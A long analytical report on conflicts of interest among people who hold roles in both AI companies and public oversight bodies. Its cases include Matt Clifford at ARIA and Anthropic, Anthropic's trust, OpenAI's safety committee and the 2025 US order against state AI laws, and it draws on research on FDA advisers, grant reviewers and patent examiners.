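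In August the interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford could hold a role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA. He would recuse himself from decisions that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic", and safeguards would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from information he obtained at ARIA. Officials wanted the terms to leave him able to carry out his full responsibilities as chair.

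On 2 September, Anthropic announced that Clifford would become its managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He would also remain chair of Entrepreneur First, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek news report. Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported Anthropic's defence that Clifford would recuse himself from matters involving the company and that ARIA's executives made the agency's procurement and programme spending decisions.

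ARIA also held a licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said Clifford had not taken part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives had handled the discussions with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", an arrangement that keeps information from someone with a conflict.

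On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role and argued that his staying on as chair of ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

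Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, quoted him as saying he didn't want the job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The business secretary asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since someone may resign under public criticism without being asked to.

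The Next Web noted that nobody had alleged impropriety by Clifford and there was no evidence of any. The dispute was about whether he should hold both posts.

Another committee chair, Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the business secretary on 7 September. In his letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked what criteria officials had used, how they had considered the appearance of a conflict, and whether they would publish their assessment. He also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation. He asked for an answer by 11 September, but no reply to him appears to be public.

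### The transition terms

McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September and set out new conditions for Clifford's last weeks as chair:

- He should stay out of discussions and decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, directly or indirectly.
- He should not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and should keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA should also avoid sharing sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately.
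- ARIA and Anthropic should agree no partnerships during the period, and he should stay out of any papers, discussions or decisions about possible ones.
- He should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions might appear to conflict with his duties as chair, and raise any concerns early.

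ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

Most of this was stricter than the August agreement as McDonald described it. The ban on partnerships was especially useful because it removed a decision, so nobody had to judge whether Clifford had stayed far enough away from it. The fortnightly reports let officials check whether he was recusing himself in practice.

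The September recusal rule may not have been stricter than the August one. The August rule covered decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. The September rule explicitly included decisions about the wider sector, but only if the benefit to Anthropic might be disproportionate. Suppose ARIA's board discussed funding hardware that would make every company's AI models cheaper to run. The August wording would seem to exclude Clifford, since Anthropic would benefit. The September wording might let him stay if Anthropic's rivals would benefit just as much. American law similarly lets advisory committee members work on rules that affect their employer, as long as the rules affect it only as part of a class.

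### Why recusal was not enough

The department had some reason to think recusal would work. ARIA's programme directors design and run its research programmes, so the chair doesn't choose most projects. Other people were already handling ARIA's dealings with Anthropic, and Clifford had accepted much more detailed restrictions in 2025. Recusal would also have let the agency keep an experienced chair, whom the government had reappointed the previous September.

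But ARIA was an awkward place to try it, because so much of the agency's work involves AI. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), in the year to March 2026 the agency changed the direction of part of its Safeguarded AI programme and doubled its investment in a programme to make AI computing cheaper, adding a £50 million laboratory for new hardware. It backed research to help AI agents negotiate securely with one another, and funded 12 projects testing whether AI systems could plan and run scientific experiments. It also appointed a chief AI scientist to help its other programmes use AI.

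A chair who stayed out of all these subjects would miss much of the board's work. Even discussing the overall budget could be difficult, because more money for immunology or climate research might mean less for AI. A narrower recusal would let the chair do more of the job, but someone would have to decide, item by item, whether Anthropic stood to benefit. The August agreement was meant to protect broadly against conflicts while leaving the chair with full responsibilities, and at this agency those two aims were probably incompatible.

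An ordinary board member can withdraw from a discussion more easily than a chair can. Max Jaderberg, who sat on ARIA's board, was also chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. If he missed an item, the chair could still lead the discussion. Clifford was the chair, and the executives on the other side of the ethical wall knew where he worked. The wall could keep documents from him, but the executives could still wonder what he would like them to decide. The experiments on accountability suggest that people adjust their views to a known audience even when nobody asks them to.

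Clifford's existing knowledge was a harder problem, because recusal affects only future decisions. He had chaired ARIA since its foundation and knew about the companies and researchers it funded. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling argued that an Anthropic executive should not have confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He listed four start-ups Anthropic had bought in 2026, including a biotechnology company for a reported $400 million.

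Darling did not show that Clifford had passed on any such information. The August terms forbade its use for Anthropic's benefit, but nobody could easily check whether he complied. If Anthropic later offered to buy a company ARIA had funded, Clifford might be unable to prove that nothing he knew had influenced the choice, even if he had no part in it. Resigning stops him learning more from ARIA, but he still knows what he learned there, and his duty of confidentiality continues after he leaves. Darling proposed a compulsory waiting period before policymakers can join companies affected by their work, which would give some of the information time to go out of date.

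Clifford's job at Anthropic made the appearance of a conflict worse, because he was hired to deal with governments, including the one that funded ARIA and appointed its chair. A minister might discuss ARIA's plans with him in one meeting and Anthropic's in the next. Even if he recused himself in ARIA's boardroom, his public post could still give him standing in the second meeting that another company's representative lacked. The August measures that McDonald described dealt only with decisions and information, but under the September terms he was not to use the chair to promote Anthropic.

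Officials had known about the job for almost five weeks before the announcement, so they had time to see these problems, and the code told them to consider reasonable perceptions. Parliament and the public could not respond until the agreement was in place, and it lasted only four days after that. There is no evidence that Clifford broke the August terms or that the recusal failed to keep him out of a decision, but it did not persuade people outside the department that he could do both jobs.

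A department could test a proposed recusal beforehand by going through the body's board papers for the past year and marking every item the chair would have missed. If these included most of the important items, the person would have to choose between the posts. McDonald described the mitigations in the letter but did not give the officials' assessment or answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal.

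McDonald asked officials to consider how the department could handle conflicts of interest better. By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have published any findings from that review. There also seemed to be no public announcement of a new ARIA chair, or confirmation that Clifford had left on 6 November as planned.

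## Rules inside AI companies and their oversight bodies

The British terms for Matt Clifford covered his work as chair of ARIA. An AI company's internal rules cover the company's side of such arrangements, including what employees may tell a government and when they can sell their shares. Companies write most of these rules to protect themselves. Some of the rules also help the public body, and others can keep useful information from it.

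### What binds a safety employee

The researcher in the hypothetical case about the incident rule works on safety at an AI company and sits on a government committee. A contract like hers would typically require her to get approval for outside work, keep company information secret and leave official statements to authorised colleagues.

When an employee asks to join an advisory committee, her manager will usually consider whether the work would take too much time, help a rival or embarrass the company. The manager has no duty to consider whether the committee will get independent advice, and may be more willing to approve the seat if the employee might influence a rule that affects the company. Approval therefore protects only the company, unless the committee's chair sees the conditions attached to it.

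Private companies generally do not have to publish their conflict-of-interest rules, but Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that covers all employees and addresses conflicts of interest. Anthropic has had to meet this requirement since it listed there in November 2026. Nasdaq does not require the code to explain how the company handles requests to advise a government.

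Confidentiality affects the committee more. The researcher knows how many reports each draft would have required from her company, but she can't tell the committee without the company's permission.

Whistleblower laws would probably not help her. As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids developers of the most capable models to punish certain safety staff who report dangers. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Harmless break-ins might not meet that test. If the committee were British, it would not be a permitted recipient.

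Federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher doesn't suspect a violation. She wants to help write a new rule, and the committee needs ordinary operating data to do that. The simplest solution is for the committee to ask every developer for its figures, so that no member has to choose between honoring her contract and advising the committee fully.

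Rules about who speaks for a company can help both sides. Gray Swan (2024), an AI security start-up, said it did not discourage employees from sharing their views on a California AI bill, but that those views did not represent the company. If the researcher's employer made a similar statement, the chair would know that the researcher was giving her own opinions. Such a rule becomes harmful if the company also insists on approving her remarks in advance.

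Companies can put financial pressure on former staff as well. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so. The company then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. A government adviser bound by such an agreement would have had a strong reason not to criticise OpenAI.

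### Pay in shares

AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees own them outright only after staying for a set period. Those who leave early normally lose their unvested shares. After four months at Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry he was warning about.

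Vested shares can also be hard to sell while a company is private. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic offered in 2025 to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their holding, for no more than $2 million. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. By its listing in November 2026, the company was valued at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times as much, although each old share gained less because the company had issued new ones. An employee who sold in 2025 to take a public post would have missed most of that rise.

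A planned stock market listing makes the conflict worse, because employees who have waited years to sell their shares can expect to do so soon, and bad news before then could lower the price or delay the sale. The researcher would have the most to lose from a public record of 40 incidents in the months before her company listed.

After a company lists its shares, employees can see how each piece of news affects their wealth. Anthropic's stock closed 17.1% above the issue price on its first day of trading, then fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Someone with $1 million of shares at the issue price would have gained $171,000 on the first day and lost up to $117,000 by the next morning.

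Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the first quarterly results, due early in 2027. After that, most must use a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum.

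Plans that fix the dates of share sales in advance mainly protect the company and its investors from insider trading. They also help a public body a little, because an adviser with such a plan can't rush to sell after hearing that a government test has gone badly. But she still gains if her advice raises the share price before the planned sale.

### An employee joins a testing body

Suppose an engineer leaves an unlisted AI developer for a full-time job at a US government testing body. She has 10,000 vested shares and 5,000 unvested ones, and the latest share price is $100. She loses the unvested shares, worth $500,000, whatever she does with the vested ones.

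The body plans 40 projects a year. Ten will test her old company's models, 20 will set testing standards that directly and predictably affect the finances of all developers, and ten will have no effect on any developer's finances. She could forfeit her vested shares, sell them, or keep them and recuse herself where the law requires it.

| | Forfeit | Sell at $100 | Keep and recuse |
|---|---|---|---|
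| Loss on leaving | $1.5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| What she has if the price rises to $150 | Nothing | $1 million in cash | $1.5 million in shares |
| What she has if the price falls to $60 | Nothing | $1 million in cash | $600,000 in shares |
| Projects open to her in the first year | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Projects open to her in the second year | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The cash figures are before tax. In the first year, the appearance rule would normally keep her out of the ten tests of her old employer's models even if she owned no shares, though the agency could authorise her to take part.

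Forfeiting the shares costs her $1 million more than selling them and gives the testing body no added benefit. Keeping them is attractive to her if she expects the price to rise, but she could then work on only a quarter of the body's projects. Selling is clearly the best of the three options for the public and is usually tolerable for her.

But selling may not be possible. If the company will buy back only 20% of her vested shares, she gets $200,000 and still has 8,000 shares. Because the shares are unlisted, none of the exemptions for small holdings applies, so she has to stay out of the same 30 projects. She would have to give up another $800,000 or wait for a listing.

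Even if her company listed its shares, she might not be able to sell all of hers quickly. If the company applied limits like Anthropic's to former staff, she could sell 800 shares on the first day and 2,800 after the first results. The other 4,400 would be worth $440,000 at $100 each, far above the $25,000 limit for working on an industry-wide rule. Selling them could take longer than the 90 days agencies normally allow, so the agency should ask the company to let her sell early before she starts work.

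The company might instead offer to let her unvested shares vest when she leaves. Federal ethics rules treat such a payment as suspect if it is worth more than $10,000, the company decides on it after learning about the government job, and it isn't part of an established pay scheme. She would then have to stay out of matters in which the company was a party for two years.

The comparison would change if she kept her company job and advised the body part-time, because under section 208 the job would still be a reason for recusal after she sold the shares.

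### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some companies have created oversight bodies whose members have less to gain from the share price. In 2023, Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company who would help it balance stockholders' interests against the public's. The board chose the first five, and the trustees have since chosen their successors in consultation with the company. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time.

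The trust's main power comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in 2024 that the trustees elected one of five directors. Under the 2026 prospectus, they elect directors to a majority of the authorised seats. The trustees also receive notice of actions that could greatly change the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, though a board majority they had chosen could presumably do so.

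Stockholders can limit this power. The original design let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, large shareholders could overrule trustees who were chosen because they had no shares.

Because the trust controls a majority of board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

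Two of Anthropic's first trustees left because of other posts. Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, stepped down in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano told TIME that he had resigned before joining the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He became the institute's head of AI safety, and Anthropic's models were among those it might test.

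These resignations protected the public side as much as the company. The law may not have required Christiano to resign, because the trust's special stock carries no economic rights, which might have left little financial interest to impute to him under section 208. Resigning avoided that argument and the need to decide which of the institute's projects he could work on.

Christiano had earlier left a company's oversight body to avoid a conflict of interest. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, he kept his government post and relied on recusal to manage the conflict. His government role had changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser, which may partly explain the different approach.

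Anthropic named four trustees in July 2026, and their other posts raise a similar question about conflicts of interest. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health nonprofit, when Anthropic announced a new director in 2024. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Richard Fontaine led the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign policy think tank, when he joined the trust.

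The fourth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had earlier co-led California's working group on frontier AI. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, according to Anthropic (2026). He planned to leave Carnegie that July to lead two programmes at Stanford University.

None of these is a government post, so they don't strictly create dual roles. But think tanks advise governments on AI, and Matheny considered that reason enough to leave. By the same reasoning, Fontaine had a potential conflict when he joined, and so did Cuéllar while he led Carnegie. Both may have managed it well, but Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment listed his posts without recusal terms, so a reader of a Carnegie paper on AI regulation could not tell from the announcement whether he had stayed out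 of the work.

The ban on trustees owning shares is still useful, because a trustee who votes to replace a director over safety loses no money if the share price falls. However, the ban does not address a trustee's loyalty to another employer.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over models. The four-person panel, chaired by Zico Kolter, could halt the release of new systems it found unsafe, according to an interview republished by Fortune (2025). Altman had led an earlier version of the committee. When OpenAI replaced him with Kolter in September 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that the change seemed intended to address potential conflicts of interest. Altman's role was a concern because a chief executive who wants to launch a product shouldn't also decide whether it is safe to launch.

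Kolter was independent of OpenAI's management but had other commitments. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board in 2024, OpenAI disclosed that he was also chief expert at Bosch, the engineering company, and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. A later biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, adds that he co-founded Gray Swan.

The university post offers some protection, because he would still have a secure career if he lost his seat on OpenAI's board. But a head of department may also want AI companies to fund research and hire graduates. Bosch seems a more distant concern, unless the committee considers a decision that affects the company as a customer.

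The closest overlap is with Gray Swan, which said in 2024 that it wanted to build products useful to all AI developers. That makes OpenAI and its rivals potential customers. If OpenAI's managers asked the committee whether a model needed another month of outside security testing, requiring the testing could create business for companies like Gray Swan, while a lenient decision could please a possible client. Kolter has the expertise the committee needs for such a question, and nothing here suggests that he has decided one improperly.

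A rule recusing Kolter from contracts with Gray Swan would be easy to define. A broader rule covering decisions about security testing would exclude him from much of the work of the committee he chairs. ARIA faced the same difficulty with Clifford. A better arrangement would let Kolter advise on how to test, while members without ties to a testing company decide how much testing to buy and from whom.

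Christiano's published recusal terms are clearer, but they cover only his government work. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement set no corresponding limit on his work for OpenAI. He also attends the for-profit company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

That gap matters to OpenAI's competitors because Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the government before his recusal, may know where their safeguards failed. Federal law forbids government employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation, but a weakness he remembers could still influence which risks he asks OpenAI to examine. He might make everyone safer by warning OpenAI about a common danger, but helping it test against a rival's confidential results would be unfair to the rival. A published rule on information from past evaluations would help him and the other developers know what information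 he may use.

Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could apply that standard to recusals by publishing how often committee members withdraw and from which kinds of decisions.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, gave up his shares in the company. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. In 2023 he also became a safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He held no public office, so his conflict was between private interests and public advocacy.

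In July 2024, shortly after Gray Swan launched, the journalist Friedman described it in *California's Controversial AI Bill* as an AI safety compliance company and suggested that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest. Fortune (2024) later summarized the critics' argument that the bill would make companies use auditing tools and that Hendrycks had invested in a company that developed them.

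Gray Swan replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor or design products to meet its auditing requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his whole financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an unpaid adviser without equity. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which defended him, valued the stake at about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for inventing the conflict.

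Critics reasonably saw Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan as a conflict of interest, even if he supported the bill for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety had warned about AI risks before Gray Swan launched, but critics did not need to prove a financial motive to object to the stake. His divestment was more reassuring than Gray Swan's promise to stay out of auditing, because a start-up can change its business plan, and without shares he could not profit from such a change.

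Some of the bill's opponents had financial interests too. They included Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Hendrycks dealt with xAI differently, by limiting his pay from the start. He told TIME he held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, still listed the same terms in April 2025. This arrangement removes his financial reason to favour xAI, but he could still feel loyal to the company or want to keep his access to Musk. A legislator taking his advice on a rule for AI developers would need to know about his position at xAI as well as his salary.

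## What dual roles do to decisions

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the assumption that a private interest can change a public decision. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI policy, but researchers have tried to in drug approval, research funding and patents. Officials and advisers in those fields make thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can compare people who had a private interest with people who didn't.

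### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. Members disclose financial ties to the drug's maker (the sponsor) and its competitors, and transcripts record their votes.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73%, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but recusals were rare. To see whether financial ties affected votes, Lurie and colleagues compared people with and without ties at the same meeting, who had all heard the same evidence about the same drug. Only 23 meetings had both a divided vote and someone with a tie.

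Voters with any tie were 10% more likely than the others to support the drug. Those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support it, even though a competitor would usually prefer the drug to fail. Ties to the sponsor made no clear difference, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened out people with the most serious sponsor ties, or that any tie might signal a friendly attitude towards industry. Banning ties would not remove that attitude if people already held it before they formed the ties.

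Excluding everyone with a tie would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have reversed the result at any of them. It would have changed the result of a 2005 meeting outside the sample, where the committee would have recommended taking two of three painkillers off the market. At that meeting, people who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among people without conflicts.

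*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with the odds for members with no ties. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean if 60% of members without ties voted for the sponsor.

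| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Would vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 88% |

Members of a sponsor's advisory board, the closest match to people who advise an AI company and a government at the same time, showed by far the largest difference. But a company chooses its own advisers and presumably prefers people who already think well of its products, so some of the difference may reflect views they held before they joined the board.

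The study found bias among people with ties to one company, but it didn't show that people with ties to several are free of it. A calculation from the study's figures suggests that the odds ratio for members with ties to both sides could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, a range that includes 1.49. Ties to several companies might still matter less, because someone who disappoints one company still has relationships with the others, and may please one of them by doing so.

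Even if it had, the finding would apply to only some AI decisions. A vote on a drug helps one company, often at its rivals' expense. A government's choice between two developers' models is similar, and an adviser with shares in both might well be neutral. But a rule on incident reporting affects all developers in much the same way, so each additional holding gives an adviser more reason to want a narrow rule.

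Later research on the FDA has not settled how much financial ties matter. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence about committee members' votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Selection probably explains part of the difference between members and speakers, because the FDA picks the committee while companies can help supportive speakers attend. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker in.

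People with industry ties may also know more. Kyle and Camara found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that FDA advisers with such ties published more and won more public research grants. They estimated that these advisers were more skilled and more inclined to vote for a drug, and that removing the ties would affect votes only slightly.

### Grant reviewers who know the field

Counting votes alone can't show whether bias or better information explains them. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) estimated the effects of both, using grant applications that committees of scientists reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health. A reviewer who works in the same area as an applicant can judge the work better, but may also want that area to receive more money.

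*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), a draft of the study, covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured an application's quality by citations to the research it proposed. She could do this even for rejected applications, because scientists often apply with nearly finished work and publish it anyway.

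Bias and expertise should affect decisions differently. Suppose weak applications normally have a 10% chance of funding and strong ones a 30% chance. A connected reviewer who is biased but no better informed might raise these chances to 15% and 35%. One who is better informed but unbiased might change them to 5% and 35%. One who is both biased and better informed might leave weak applications at 10% and raise strong ones to 40%.

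Li found both effects. She compared applicants with the same number of connected reviewers at a meeting but different numbers of connected permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. In the draft, each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chances by 3.1%, about as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with these connections were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely connected reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

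This result narrowly favors expertise, and the published article says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because researchers in a well-connected field may cite each other's work whether or not it is the best.

The result could be better or worse in AI policy, where an adviser's bias can have a different source from their expertise. The grant reviewers' bias came from the same work that gave them their knowledge, so a committee couldn't remove one and keep the other. An adviser's shares in an AI developer may create a much larger bias, but they add nothing to the adviser's knowledge, so a government can require their sale without losing expertise, provided the adviser still accepts the post. An adviser's loyalty to a current employer is more like the reviewers' bias, because the job is also the source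 of the knowledge.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

Some of the best evidence that a private interest can change official decisions comes from officials who move to private employers. US patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. The patent office assigns applications within each technical area roughly at random, so examiners can't choose easy cases from firms they like.

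*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker applications.

Two other explanations could produce the same gap in grants. An examiner might admire a firm's work and later join it for that reason, or a firm might recruit examiners who had already been generous to it. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several further comparisons to test these possibilities:

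- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, as if they were trying to please several possible employers.
- The gap was larger in years when firms were hiring more.
- Examiners who later left for a firm were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to find work. Those who stayed at the patent office were not.

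Tabakovic and Wollmann stressed that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern as an explicit deal. They also warned against concluding that the government should restrict where examiners can work next, because a ban might deter talented people from joining the patent office and the hope of a better job might make examiners work harder.

The result may not hold elsewhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies that found no sign of such favouritism among bank examiners, and one that found law firms defending companies against the financial markets regulator hired the regulator's harsher prosecutors. An examiner also only hopes for a job at the firm, while a person with a dual role already has one. That could influence their judgement more strongly, but it also makes the tie easier for an agency to see and to manage with recusal.

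### What it would take to show an effect on AI policy

A dual role changed a government decision if the decision would have been different had the same adviser held only the public post. This is hard to show for a decision like an AI action plan, because a government publishes one plan and doesn't choose its advisers at random. Evidence that the adviser was influential isn't enough, because governments appoint advisers to influence decisions.

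An investigator can get some idea of what would have happened otherwise by looking at a similar government whose advisers had no stake, or at the same government before the adviser arrived. A record of who argued what, especially one that includes early drafts, can show whether the adviser changed anyone's mind. The investigator then has to consider rival explanations, most commonly that the people in charge already agreed with the policy, since politicians tend to appoint advisers whose opinions they like.

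In the invented incident-rule case, suppose the committee adopts the narrow draft after hearing the researcher. That alone wouldn't show that her job at the company affected the decision. If the minutes show that most of the other members had preferred the narrow draft before she spoke, and a committee in another country with no company staff on it chose much the same rule, her job probably made little difference. The case against her would be much stronger if the minutes showed that most members favoured the broad draft until she called it unworkable, and a saved file showed that she had called it manageable a week earlier. Even then, she might have changed her view because she learned something new that week, rather than because of her employer's interest.

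### The British action plan

Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, and the British government accepted them all. Clifford led the review while holding investments in many technology companies, though officials had agreed conditions with him to manage the conflicts.

The government's acceptance of every recommendation is weak evidence of Clifford's influence. If it had rejected 20, a researcher could check whether recommendations that helped companies like those in Clifford's portfolio were accepted more often than the rest. Without any rejections, that comparison is impossible. Ministers had commissioned the review, and it was published about four months after it ended. An adviser who knows what ministers want can leave out whatever they would refuse, and so can the officials who help prepare the plan. Full acceptance may therefore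 mean that the government followed Clifford's advice, that he anticipated what it wanted, or some of each.

Prior agreement explains parts of the plan well. Labour's election manifesto, published in June 2024 before the review began, had already promised a National Data Library and fewer planning barriers to data centres. The plan developed both ideas.

It explains the recommendations on computing less well. In August 2024 the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced. Five months later it accepted Clifford's recommendation to expand the public computing capacity available for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. The review may well have helped change ministers' minds, although the earlier decision also depended on whether money had been set aside. But even if Clifford persuaded them, that would show the influence of his advice, not of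 his investments. The European Commission, which didn't depend on his advice, also announced large public investments in AI computing in early 2025.

The public record shows what Clifford recommended, much of what he owned and what the government did. The published plan doesn't show who proposed each recommendation or what the review considered and dropped. If his interests had any effect, it was most likely during drafting, for example in keeping a proposal to regulate a particular kind of company out of the final text. There is no evidence that this happened. The most direct way to check would be to publish the drafts, with a note of the discussions Clifford stayed out of.

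### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to draft a proposal for a single federal framework. Sacks still had AI investments at the time, under an ethics waiver.

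His role in the policy is much easier to establish than Clifford's influence on any one recommendation, because the order names his post. A company that operates across the United States would also plausibly save money by following one set of rules instead of fifty. That is enough to show a conflict of interest, but not that the order would have been different without it.

The main rival explanation is that the White House wanted the policy anyway. The American Institute of Physics reported that Congress considered similar bans twice in 2025 at the White House's urging and removed them both times amid bipartisan opposition. Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* reported that Kratsios defended the policy before a House subcommittee in January 2026 and called for a single national rule book.

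These attempts show that the policy had support beyond Sacks, but they don't show that it came before him, because he had been the president's adviser since January 2025, before both attempts. Before his appointment, the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. This suggests that the party already favoured lighter regulation, but the platform did not mention overriding state AI laws.

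The period after Sacks left provides another comparison. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work of Sacks and a colleague. Baasch had worked with both of them to promote federal rules that would override state ones. Because this work continued after Sacks left, the policy probably had other supporters. But this comparison is also imperfect, because Sacks had helped set the policy's direction and still co-chaired the president's science council. Kratsios isn't a neutral comparison, since he came to the White House from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

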